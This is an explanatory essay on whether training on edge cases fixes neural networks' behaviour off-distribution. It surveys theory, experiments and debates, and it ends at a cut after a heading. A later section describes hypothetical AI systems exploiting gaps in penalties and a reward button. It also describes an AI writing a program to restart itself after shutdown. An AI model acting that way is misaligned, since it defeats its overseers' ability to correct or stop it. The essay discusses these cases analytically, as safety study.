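# Does adding edge cases to training data fix how neural networks behave off-distribution?

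## What training data settles about unfamiliar inputs, and what it leaves open

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a neural network to handle inputs unlike the ones it learned from. Networks are often bad at it. A vision system trained on daytime pictures makes mistakes at night, and a driving system that knows stop signs at junctions may not cope with a lorry carrying a load of them. The usual fix is to collect examples of such situations, called edge cases, and train on them too. Researchers disagree about whether this fixes the underlying weakness or only the kinds of failure included in the new data. Much of the disagreement is about how far training determines a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

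A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs examples, each an input paired with the right output, and a loss, which measures how far the network's output lies from the right one. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to lower the average loss. The examples come from a training distribution, meaning the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that the collection process produces. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, write the quantity at stake as a risk:

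R(h; D) = the average, over inputs x drawn from D, of loss(h(x), h\*(x))

Here h is the network, h\* is the correct function and D is a distribution of inputs. An input that makes up a millionth of D gets a millionth of the weight in this average. An input that D never produces gets no weight, so the network's output on it does not affect the training risk.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that training data alone cannot determine the correct answers for inputs outside the training distribution's support, which is the set of inputs it can produce. Suppose a region of inputs, A, never occurs in training but does occur in use. Take two versions of a yes-or-no task that agree everywhere outside A and give opposite answers to every input inside it. Both versions generate the same training data, so a learner that has only this data must return the same network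 for both. That network is right on each input in A under one version and wrong under the other, so under at least one version it gets at least half of A wrong. A larger sample from the same distribution does not help, because it would also be the same under both versions.

The proof shows only that training data alone cannot guarantee correct behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Many different functions fit any training set, and the network's design and training procedure together determine which one it learns. That function may still suit the task, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

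### Three things people call an edge case

Some edge cases are present in the training data but rare. Sara Beery, a computer scientist who works on identifying animals in pictures from fixed cameras, described one in a 2024 lecture at MIT. Her training data had a great many raccoons at night but only a few in the daytime, and the network did much worse on the daytime raccoons even though it had trained on some. In such cases, the data provide only weak evidence about the right answer. If no input is more than κ times as common in use as in training, the average loss in use cannot exceed κ times the average loss in training. With κ = 2, the average loss can at most double, but with κ = 1,000, a network that errs on one training input in a thousand could err on every input in use without violating the bound.

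Average error also hides such failures. In Beery's example, a network that gets half of a minority group wrong has only 10 per cent error overall if the group is a fifth of the data and the network gets everything else right. The natural remedy is to add more examples of the group or give the existing ones more weight.

Other edge cases combine familiar features in a new way, like the lorry full of stop signs or the camels in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the collection has no camels on grass, though it has plenty of grass. These inputs lie outside the support, and Zhao's proof covers them, but the learner has seen their features separately. Netanyahu and colleagues show that a learner can fill in missing combinations when the correct function has a simple enough structure, roughly when it is a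 sum of a few products, each multiplying a part that depends on the first feature by a part that depends on the second. Without some such structure, they note, a new combination may be as hard as any other unfamiliar input.

The remaining edge cases contain something wholly new, such as a colour, an object or a range of values that appeared nowhere in training.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models and found that correlated attributes in the training data did the most damage, followed by missing values, then scarce ones. They built the training sets from image collections with labelled attributes. In one set, red shapes were scarce. In another, there were no blue shapes. In a third, colour went with shape, so that squares were red and hearts blue in all but 1 per cent of images. The test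 images mixed all the attributes evenly. Correlated attributes were probably the most harmful because a network can lower its training loss almost as much by wrongly going by colour as by going by shape.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended one. Beery's simplest example is a set of handwritten 4s and 9s in which every 4 has a white pixel in the corner and every 9 has one just beside the corner. A network can classify those images perfectly using only the pixel's position.

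All of these cases change which inputs appear but not the right answer to each input. This is called covariate shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained by day and used at night. Covariate shift is one kind of distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. In a label shift, the proportions of the answers change while each class looks the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another. In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, for instance because a law has changed, and the old examples become wrong. Adding edge cases is mainly a response to covariate shift. Zhao warns that naming a shift does not guarantee that the supposedly stable part is stable, so someone still has to check.

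### What networks do beyond their data

The clearest results concern networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the input is a single number, the network's graph is a chain of straight segments, which can follow a curve closely if the segments are short.

Outside the training range, there are no examples to shape a network's output. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a range of functions, then fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range, moving outwards from the origin. The fit (R², where 1 is a perfect line) was always above 0.99. The design of ReLU networks guarantees that the output eventually straightens, and these experiments showed that trained networks do so almost immediately. For two-layer networks, Xu and colleagues also proved how fast the slope settles, assuming infinite width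 and infinitely small training steps.

Such a network will therefore get most curved functions wrong outside its data, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments it failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. It can get linear functions right, but only if the examples surround the origin in every direction. The position of the examples mattered as well as their number, since the errors grew much larger when they confined some input dimensions to values of one sign or held one fixed.

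Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks with different kinds of unit on x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. The network of sigmoid units, which level off at both extremes, flattened out at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in the transformers behind language models, also gave straight lines. At x = 200, the GELU network returned about 1,100, while the true square is 40,000.

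In the same work, Rocha and colleagues tested how extra data affects error inside the training range. They fixed a ReLU network at twelve hidden units, which allows at most twelve bends, and raised the number of examples from 5 to 150. The error fell by a factor of about eight, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Nearly all the gain came from placing the bends better. Their positive control is the function |x|, two straight lines meeting at zero. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, and if the training range contains the corner, the network continues it correctly to any distance.

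*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern from straight-line growth in networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images and some text. As inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the overall frequency of each class. The pattern held across eight datasets and several kinds of network and loss. The paper's explanation is that an unfamiliar input lines up poorly with the weights, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed terms in each layer dominate, and those terms add up to roughly the best constant. The paper also reports exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool the network, and does not claim to establish exactly when the drift occurs.

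The choice of loss determines the constant, so it can be used to make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. Guessing a class without seeing the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so it is better to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

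Language models show something similar. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, some of which were beyond its knowledge. When they labelled those unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to other questions it could not answer. The same number of "I don't know" labels did not have this effect when placed without regard to familiarity. A modest set of well-chosen examples therefore improved the model's default response to questions outside that set, without teaching it the answers.

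Later work on network design supports the same conclusion. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved, again for infinitely wide networks, that a single layer-normalisation step (which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard spread) keeps the output bounded however far the input lies from the data. On proteins larger than any in training, normalised networks explained about 50 per cent of the variation in the target, against 31 per cent for a plain network, though the two performed almost equally well on proteins of familiar size. They acknowledge that an output that levels off is wrong where the true trend continues in a straight line.

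Rocha and colleagues attribute the two patterns to different settings. Networks with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded numerical output extrapolate in straight lines. Classifiers cannot do this because their outputs are probabilities. Normalisation and high-dimensional inputs also make drift towards a constant more likely. They consider the drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling answer than an absurd one.

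### A worked example

Suppose a network fits x² perfectly up to x = a, then continues in a straight line along the tangent at that point. The tangent has slope 2a, so at a distance k past a, the network outputs a² + 2ak. The true value is (a + k)² = a² + 2ak + k², so the error is k² regardless of a.

| Data reach up to | Input | Network's output | True square | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
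| 10 | 13 | 160 | 169 | 9 |
| 100 | 103 | 10,600 | 10,609 | 9 |

Widening the range of the training data moves the edge of that range, but the network's error at a given distance beyond the edge stays the same. A network that had learned to square numbers would be right at 6, 13 and a million without more data.

Widening the training range still helps. The error at x = 13 is 100 with data up to 3, 9 with data up to 10, and zero with data up to 13. If we know that inputs will never exceed 13, collecting examples up to 13 solves the problem completely, whether or not the network has learned squaring. The error also shrinks as a fraction of the true value, from a quarter in the first row to less than a thousandth in the last.

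Real networks follow the tangent only roughly. The GELU network of Rocha and colleagues gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the tangent at 3 would give 1,191. Many networks drift to a constant instead. Photographs and sentences have no single axis along which to measure k, and a new photograph may be close to the data in one respect and far from it in another. A network's design can also supply the missing rule. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units compute squares extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer version did not. The example shows only that a network can fit more and more data without getting closer to the rule behind them.

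### Two meanings of "fix"

Engineers commonly add difficult examples in two ways without collecting new ones. Data augmentation alters existing examples, such as by blurring or rotating images. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on the artificial shifts from about 62 to 70 per cent for networks trained from scratch, but on real-world collections it helped only networks pretrained on a large general image set. Adversarial training searches during training for alterations that make the current network fail, then trains the network on them.

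Whether adding edge cases fixes a network depends on whether the goal is fewer failures in use or reliability in unforeseen situations. Beery describes a robot vacuum cleaner that drove through dog mess and spread it around the house. The makers collected a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess. A customer replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his robot mistook the black stripes on his rug for the edge of a drop and would not cross them. If the pictures worked, the robot made fewer messes, but it was no more reliable in situations that nobody had thought to list.

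The first sense is about averages. If a situation accounts for one failure in five, eliminating those failures cuts the total by a fifth, even if the repair helps nowhere else. How far a series of such repairs can go depends on how much of real use falls in the long tail of situations that are each very rare. Beery thinks that training data representative of the place of use usually works better than cleverer methods, but also that nobody can anticipate every way the world will change. The two views are compatible because her advice about data is for people who know where their system will be used.

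Testing the second sense requires keeping at least one kind of failure out of training, adding examples of the others, and comparing the network's performance on the held-out kind with that of an otherwise identical network trained without the additions. If performance does not improve, the added data helped at most with the kinds of failure they covered. Fresh examples of those same kinds cannot replace this test, because a network trained on a thousand foggy streets may do well on the next foggy street and still do as badly as before in snow.

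This test can mislead in several ways. The result depends on how kinds of input are defined, and if mist and fog count as two kinds, nearly any repair will pass. The held-out kind must also be absent from earlier training, which is hard to establish for networks trained on much of the internet. A network may improve on the held-out kind only because it has become more accurate in general, so some researchers measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts.

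In the x² example, extending the training data from 3 to 10 cuts the error at 13 from 100 to 9, even though 13 was never in the training data and the network is no closer to learning to square its input. Good performance on one held-out kind of input may therefore mean only that the new data came close to it. Testing on several held-out kinds, at different distances from the added data, gives stronger evidence. If the improvement shrinks with distance, the added data has only extended the range of inputs the network handles well; if it doesn't, the network has probably learned something closer to the rule.

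## The view that added edge cases only patch particular failures

Some researchers expect that training a driving network on fog, glare and darkness will not make it any better in snow. They think each batch of added edge cases patches the kinds of failure it contains and leaves the network's handling of other kinds about the same. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for something close to this since 1998. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint about language models in November 2025, and a group at the chipmaker Nvidia published an engineering version of the argument in 2026. They give different reasons, some stronger than others.

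### Many functions fit the enlarged data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of their examples is an epidemic model. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each case infects per day and D is the number of days a case stays infectious. An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.4 and D = 5 both grow at a rate of 0.2, or about 22 per cent a day, so early case counts fit both equally well. Yet in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with 15 per cent.

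A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, while the epidemic model has two. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed sets the starting weights, among other things. The networks scored 75.9 per cent, give or take 0.1, on ordinary test photographs and 19.7 per cent, give or take 2.4, on pixelated versions. A network's score on one such stress test also poorly predicted its score on another.

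On this view, adding pixelated pictures to the training data rules out only the networks that fail on pixelated pictures. A great many networks remain that handle both ordinary and pixelated pictures. The data doesn't determine how those networks handle snow, so the one that training produces may do well or badly in it. Adding snowy pictures leaves the same problem for the next condition missing from the data.

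Like Zhao's proof, this argument shows that a repaired network can fail elsewhere, but not that it probably will. The pixelation figures suggest that training strongly favors some of the functions that fit the data over others, though in this case it favored bad ones. The networks' scores fell together by 56 points but differed from one another by only two or three, so most of the fall must come from something the networks shared. D'Amour and colleagues did not test what happens when edge cases are added to the training data. They propose adding requirements for choosing among networks that look equally good.

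### Marcus and the training space

Marcus offers a reason to expect trained networks to generalize badly. In the main experiment in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), a small network had to copy strings of ten binary digits. It learned to do this when trained on all 1,024 strings. Marcus then trained a new network without the strings ending in 1. It copied the first nine digits of the omitted strings correctly but always put a 0 at the end, so ten 1s came out as nine 1s and a 0. When he informally gave people a shorter version of the puzzle, they copied the last digit too.

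Marcus himself says the training strings do not settle who is right. There are 512 strings ending in 1, and the answer to each could end in either digit, so 2^512 rules for the final digit fit the data. Adding twelve of these strings to the training data still leaves 2^500 rules. People face the same ambiguity but choose copying immediately, so the number of remaining rules matters less than which one the learner prefers.

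The network's preference comes from the way training adjusts its weights. For a connection into an output unit, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the output unit × activity of the unit feeding it

The error signal for an output unit depends only on that unit's own target and activity. The tenth output unit was trained on hundreds of examples in which the correct output was 0, so it learned to output 0. The nine neighbouring units learned to copy their inputs, but this did not change the weights leading into the tenth. Similarly, if an input unit's activity is always zero, its outgoing weights never change. The network still failed when Marcus varied the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of hidden units and layers.

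He argues that more examples of the same kind do not help. A network of this type could learn to complete "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. He also tried examples of a different kind. He first taught a network to copy all the strings, including those ending in 1, and then taught it to reverse strings using only those ending in 0. It did not learn to reverse those ending in 1, so its practice with that final digit in copying had not carried over to reversing.

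Marcus's claim is narrower than the view that added edge cases only patch particular failures. He defines the training space as every possible combination of the feature values that occurred in training. If camels and grass both appear in the training pictures, a camel on grass lies inside the training space even if no picture shows the two together. He argues that networks fail outside this space. Inside it, he writes, they sometimes generalise, depending on the network and the task.

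It also covers only networks that train each connection independently. Many later designs use the same weights in several places. A network that applied one small set of weights to each digit in turn would copy the tenth digit after training on the other nine. In Marcus's sentence experiments every word had its own unit, so a new word such as "blicket" activated an untrained unit. Current language models split an unfamiliar word into familiar fragments and can copy those fragments from earlier in the text, so they complete "a blicket is a" easily. The training space, as Marcus defines it, depends on how a network represents its inputs, so for these models the new word lies inside it.

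That is partly a point in Marcus's favour, since he always proposed changing the design rather than the data. His model of a good design is a microprocessor's copy instruction, which works on any string of bits, including those the machine has never processed. He repeated the argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003), and in a later Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he maintained that the 1998 experiments "continue to hold validity to this day". He cited tests of newer networks by Brenden Lake, Marco Baroni and others, who study compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

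### Counting the combinations

The simplest argument for the patching view also concerns new combinations, which can be too numerous to collect. If a driving scene is described by 20 features, such as the weather, the light and the road surface, and each can take five values, there are 5^20 possible scenes, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A fleet of cars that recorded a million new scenes every day would need more than 260,000 years to record them all, and a twenty-first feature would make it five times as long. Some tasks have few enough inputs that a network can be trained on all of them. Marcus describes a 1989 network by the psychologist James McClelland that judged which way a balance beam would tip, with five positions and five weights on each side. McClelland trained it on all 625 possible inputs.

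The count for driving assumes that a network must learn each combination separately. If each feature contributes to the answer independently of the others, the network has only 20 × 5 = 100 contributions to learn, one for each value of each feature. If the answer is the sum of those contributions, 81 well-chosen examples without errors determine it completely, because one sets a starting level and each of the 20 features needs four more to fix the differences between its five values. Between these extremes, the number of examples needed depends on how many features have to be considered together.

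| Features that must be considered together | Combinations of values to learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 142,500 |
| All 20 | about 95,000,000,000,000 |

In driving, the right response to one feature sometimes depends on another. A red light means stop, unless a police officer is waving traffic through. But the right response to that officer is unlikely to also depend on the road surface, the colour of the next car and many other features. If most decisions depend on two or three features at a time, the training data needs thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples, which companies can collect.

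Nobody can list every edge case, but a network may not need the full list if it learns features separately. Training does not guarantee that it will. For example, a network that recognises camels by the sand around them has not learned "camel" and "desert" as separate features. The number of possible edge cases is a good argument against relying on enumeration alone to make a network reliable.

### Repairs follow the failures people notice

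Even a long list of repairs may miss important failures. A failure enters the repair data only after someone has recognised it and thought it worth fixing. The data will therefore contain too many failures that are common, conspicuous or embarrassing, and too few that look like success. Users may never complain when a network gives a plausible middling answer to a strange input, the behaviour that worried Rocha and colleagues. If the test cases come from the same complaints, the scores will go up whether or not anything else has improved.

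Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, criticise companies that depend on this kind of loop, in which engineers log an error, gather similar data, retrain and wait for the next error. They point to a fatal crash in 2023, when a car on a driver-assistance system hit a parked fire engine. They knew of no further fire-engine crashes, so they infer that the maker had probably fixed that scenario. In 2025 a car from the same maker failed at a stopped school bus with its lights on. Both situations require much the same response from a driver, who should stop for the public-service vehicle and watch for people around it.

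The example is weaker than it looks, because Chang and colleagues have no direct evidence that the maker patched anything, and an absence of reported crashes could have other causes. In the news reports they cite, the first Tesla was on Autopilot and the second was on Full Self-Driving, which is a different product. The second event was also a test, in which the car knocked down child-sized dummies.

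Their mathematical argument is clearer. Suppose a system fails in 1,000 distinct scenarios, all equally common, and meets one randomly chosen scenario per round. If the engineers' repair works half the time, the first success takes two rounds on average. When one unrepaired scenario is left, it comes up only once in a thousand rounds, so the last success takes 2,000. In general, with M scenarios and a success rate of p, the expected total is

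(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

which here comes to about 15,000 rounds. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after the collector who already has nearly the whole set and keeps drawing duplicates. Now suppose that the scenarios fall into ten groups of 100, each with a shared cause, and that engineers try to repair the cause. Even if this works only one time in ten, the same formula with M = 10 and p = 0.1 gives about 293 rounds.

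The saving is large, but the model assumes what is in dispute, namely that a repair aimed at one scenario never helps with another, while a successful repair of a cause always fixes the whole group. Chang and colleagues accept that a network might infer a broader rule after seeing enough rare combinations, and that ordinary reactive repair may be enough where the possible errors are few or share no causes. Another problem with the groups is that a category that makes sense to people, such as "public-service vehicles", will not much help a network that identifies fire engines by their red paint.

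A similar bias may affect the training of language models. Developers now use a good deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding in training environments such as sets of programming problems. In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that companies have whole teams producing new environments, and that these teams take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests on which they want a new model to do well. He offered this as one possible explanation of why models did so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduced a second one, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second. His other possible explanation was that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused.

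Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel predicted that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are a more extreme case of the first student, because developers collect every past competition problem and then generate variations on them.

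The comparison is persuasive about the students, but it does not isolate the effect of practice. A student who does nearly as well with a hundredth of the practice was probably more able to start with, and Sutskever says that the second student has "it". The comparison therefore doesn't show that the other student's extra 9,900 hours were useless outside competitions, let alone harmful. It does show that a high score can mean different things depending on how much preparation went into it.

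Sutskever claims more broadly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have supplied much of what driving needs, such as good vision, but Sutskever doubts that it did so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped us for them. He concludes that people have some better way of learning, and that their example proves one is possible. He is therefore criticizing current training methods rather than claiming that neural networks have a fixed limit. Patel suggested to him that developers can either keep increasing the number and variety of training environments or look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in others.

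### When the system looks for the next best option

The failures described so far occur when a network happens to receive an unfamiliar input, but a system that pursues a goal may actively find them. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website with many articles by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people with their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any plan that does so. It then turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to advertise it.

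Some made-up scores show why the replacement tends to resemble what it replaces. If heroin scores 100, cocaine 98, an unlisted drug 97 and telling jokes 40, a penalty on heroin leaves cocaine at the top, because cocaine scores well for the same reason heroin did. The system tells jokes only once the programmers have penalised every option that scores above 40, and it stops when it finds another.

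Arbital gives three conditions for this to happen. The system must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion, the range of options must be too rich for anyone to check, and the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can check that no other square works just like the centre. A related article, *Patch resistant*, adds the case of a shutdown button. If programmers penalise an AI for deleting its shutdown code, it might write a program that restarts it after a shutdown, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal.

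A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* recounts a real case from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found a powerful trick of swapping damaged warships with fuel tenders behind the lines. The organisers changed the rules for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one of the new ones involved damaged ships sinking themselves to avoid slowing the fleet. The case didn't involve added training data, but the program did respond to a prohibition by exploiting its gaps. Experiments with Go programs have shown that an outside opponent can search for gaps too.

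Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, wrote in reply to the Arbital article that sensible people would not build a system to maximise a stated goal minus a list of penalties, since such a design looks hopeless for many other reasons. Yudkowsky suspected that more promising designs would also end up searching for a maximum.

The argument may apply less to training data than to penalties, because a network may infer something wider from an example, whereas a penalty covers only what its wording covers. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Told not to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Its programmers could keep adding colours, or they could give it the accumulated prohibitions as examples and have it learn what they have in common. Arbital argues that this probably could not work for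 human values in general, because they are too complicated for a set of labelled examples to cover. *Patch resistant* allows that skills may be different. A system that can prove very hard theorems in several areas of mathematics can probably prove others without special help, because mathematical ability seems to have a common core. Human values may have no such core, in which case getting one of them right would not mean getting the others right.

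One commenter on the vase example suggested that networks might avoid loopholes because they tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for each colour not yet mentioned. Another replied that this works only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than the rule the person intended, and it fits every example just as well.

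## The view that broad enough training data removes the problem

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks language models have already shown that broad data produces general ability. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with Patel, he recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and that doing better on such text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and around then he began to notice that a model given a list of house sizes and prices would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, though it had not been trained on that exact problem. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize similarly as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic collects training environments "because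 we want to generalize", not to teach every skill one by one.

The story has more than one possible explanation. Varied text may have taught the model a general skill of continuing patterns, or the web may contain so many tables of numbers that a list of house prices was already familiar. Size may also have mattered, since GPT-2 was more than ten times as large as GPT-1. Similarly, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that vision models trained on web pictures may do well on distorted test images only because their training data contained the same distortions.

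People often conflate three claims about broad training data. The first is that it can cover nearly every input a network receives in use, so little remains off-distribution. The second is that varied data makes shortcuts fail during training, so the general rule becomes the easier solution. The third, more modest claim is that engineers should identify a class of situations where the network fails and train on many variations of it, rather than fix one incident at a time.

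### Covering nearly everything met in use

Absorption does not require networks to generalise any better than they do now. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes it as the bet behind automating office work. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he doubts that developers have made much progress in learning from less. For each skill, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. Nobody would train a person this way, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions, and common tasks come up often enough to be worth the trouble. Patel leaves open how much of a given job consists of problems far from any training data, but he thinks it is a lot for software engineering, and he would bet on more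 demand for human engineers in 2028 than when he wrote.

Learning theory puts the idea more exactly. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new one. For any filter the learner could choose, they prove that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ d + λ

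The error on old data is the share of the current users' email that the filter gets wrong. The distance d depends on how often the available filters disagree with each other. Any two filters disagree on some share of the old email and some share of the new, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of filters. New email in an unusual typeface adds nothing to d if none of the filters responds to typefaces. The best shared rule is the one filter with the lowest combined error on both sets of email, and the last term, λ, is that combined error.

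The proof compares the filter with the best shared rule. On new email, the filter can be wrong only where that rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on new email than on old email, and on old email they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. For example, if the filter gets 2 per cent of the old email wrong, ½ d is 10 percentage points and the best shared rule gets 1 per cent of each set wrong, the filter's error for the new user is at most 2 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 14 per cent.

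Collecting email from more kinds of user mainly shrinks d. It may raise the error on old data, since a more varied collection is harder to fit. It can't reduce λ much if people disagree about whether the same newsletter is spam, because then no single filter suits everyone. Ben-David and colleagues also consider a new user who has labelled a few messages. If training gives these messages a weight of α and the old ones 1 − α, the new user's error differs from the weighted error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). In the example, this limit falls from 12 points at α = 0 to 6 at α = ½ and zero at α = 1. Training at α = 1 is the purest form of absorption, since it uses only the new user's messages. But a few messages give a noisy estimate of that user's error, so giving them all the weight may be a mistake.

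The bound is no use for inputs that the training data still doesn't cover. Suppose one kind of message never occurs in the old email, and two of the available filters disagree about every such message but agree about everything else. If the new email consists entirely of these messages, ½ d is 100 points and the bound allows any error, much as Zhao's proof would suggest. If they make up only 1 per cent of otherwise unchanged email, they add one point to ½ d, and the bound is low even for a filter that gets every one of them wrong. Estimating d also requires a sample of the new inputs, which nobody has for an unforeseen situation.

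Broader training data can still make failures much rarer. If a network fails on half of the inputs its training data doesn't cover, and those make up a tenth of the inputs it receives, they cause five failures per hundred inputs. Cutting their share to a hundredth reduces that to one failure per two hundred inputs, though the network handles uncovered inputs no better than before.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some inputs will always fall outside the training data. No training set contains events that happened after it was collected, or a company's private documents. Coverage can also differ between stages of training. A coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text from the web but none of the instructions that developers later use to make the model helpful. Wang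 and colleagues want systems that recognise such cases and then look things up, use a calculator or ask a person. They are right about missing facts, but this weakens the case for broad training data less than it seems. Developers can train a model to look things up, and answering a question about yesterday's news then requires only a familiar procedure.

### Making the shortcut fail

The claim that the network finds the underlying rule is more ambitious, and it answers the objection that many functions fit any training set, because what matters is which one the network learns. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), an ordinary classifier that finds a shortcut soon fits most of its training examples confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens, leaving little training signal for learning the intended features, and the network memorises the few examples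 where the shortcut fails.

A made-up example shows how variety might change this. Suppose that a learner prefers the rule that takes the fewest bits to write down, including a list of its exceptions. "Sand means camel" takes 100 bits, a proper description of a camel takes 1,100, and each exception takes 10. If one picture in a hundred breaks the shortcut, exceptions add 0.1 bits per picture, and the proper description becomes the shorter option only after 10,000 pictures. If half the pictures break it, exceptions add 5 bits per picture, and the proper description becomes shorter after 200.

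*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) works out this kind of accounting, and there too the switch comes sooner when the simple feature is a poorer predictor. In one of its experiments, a network relied most on the robust feature, the digit shown in the picture, when it had a middling amount of data. With more data of the same sort, it switched from that feature to a more complicated solution that predicted the training answers better but included unreliable features. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains why a large variety of tasks makes memorising them too complex to be favoured, but finds that wider networks keep memorising for longer.

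The training data also needs the right kind of variety. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on one instruction filmed from one camera position and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first instruction. Even three models trained on a collection of over a million robot episodes made this kind of mistake. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, they went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

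Large robot collections join many smaller ones, each with its own scenes and tasks. Xing and colleagues model this with two sets of recordings that share no camera positions and no object positions. They measure how strongly the camera position is tied to the object position, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety inside the two sets, in bits. With a single camera position and a single object position in each set, C is 0 and the tie is perfect. With eight equally common values of each, C is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25.

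That fall makes the data look somewhat better than they are. The camera position still reveals which set a scene comes from, and therefore which eight object positions to expect, although there is more left to predict. Mixing the sets removes this link. If both contain the same camera positions and object positions in the same proportions, the camera position gives no information about the object position. Recording thousands of new scenes within each set could leave the shortcut in place, while far fewer scenes recorded across the two sets could remove it.

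*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* criticizes rebalancing methods because they often require knowing the coming shift exactly, while a real problem may contain many misleading correlations. Proponents of very broad data hope it will break most of these correlations without anyone having to list them. That is plausible for the correlation between camels and sand, since the internet has images of camels in zoos, on roads and in cartoons, but less plausible for a correlation that appears throughout the internet.

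### Why almost every input is new

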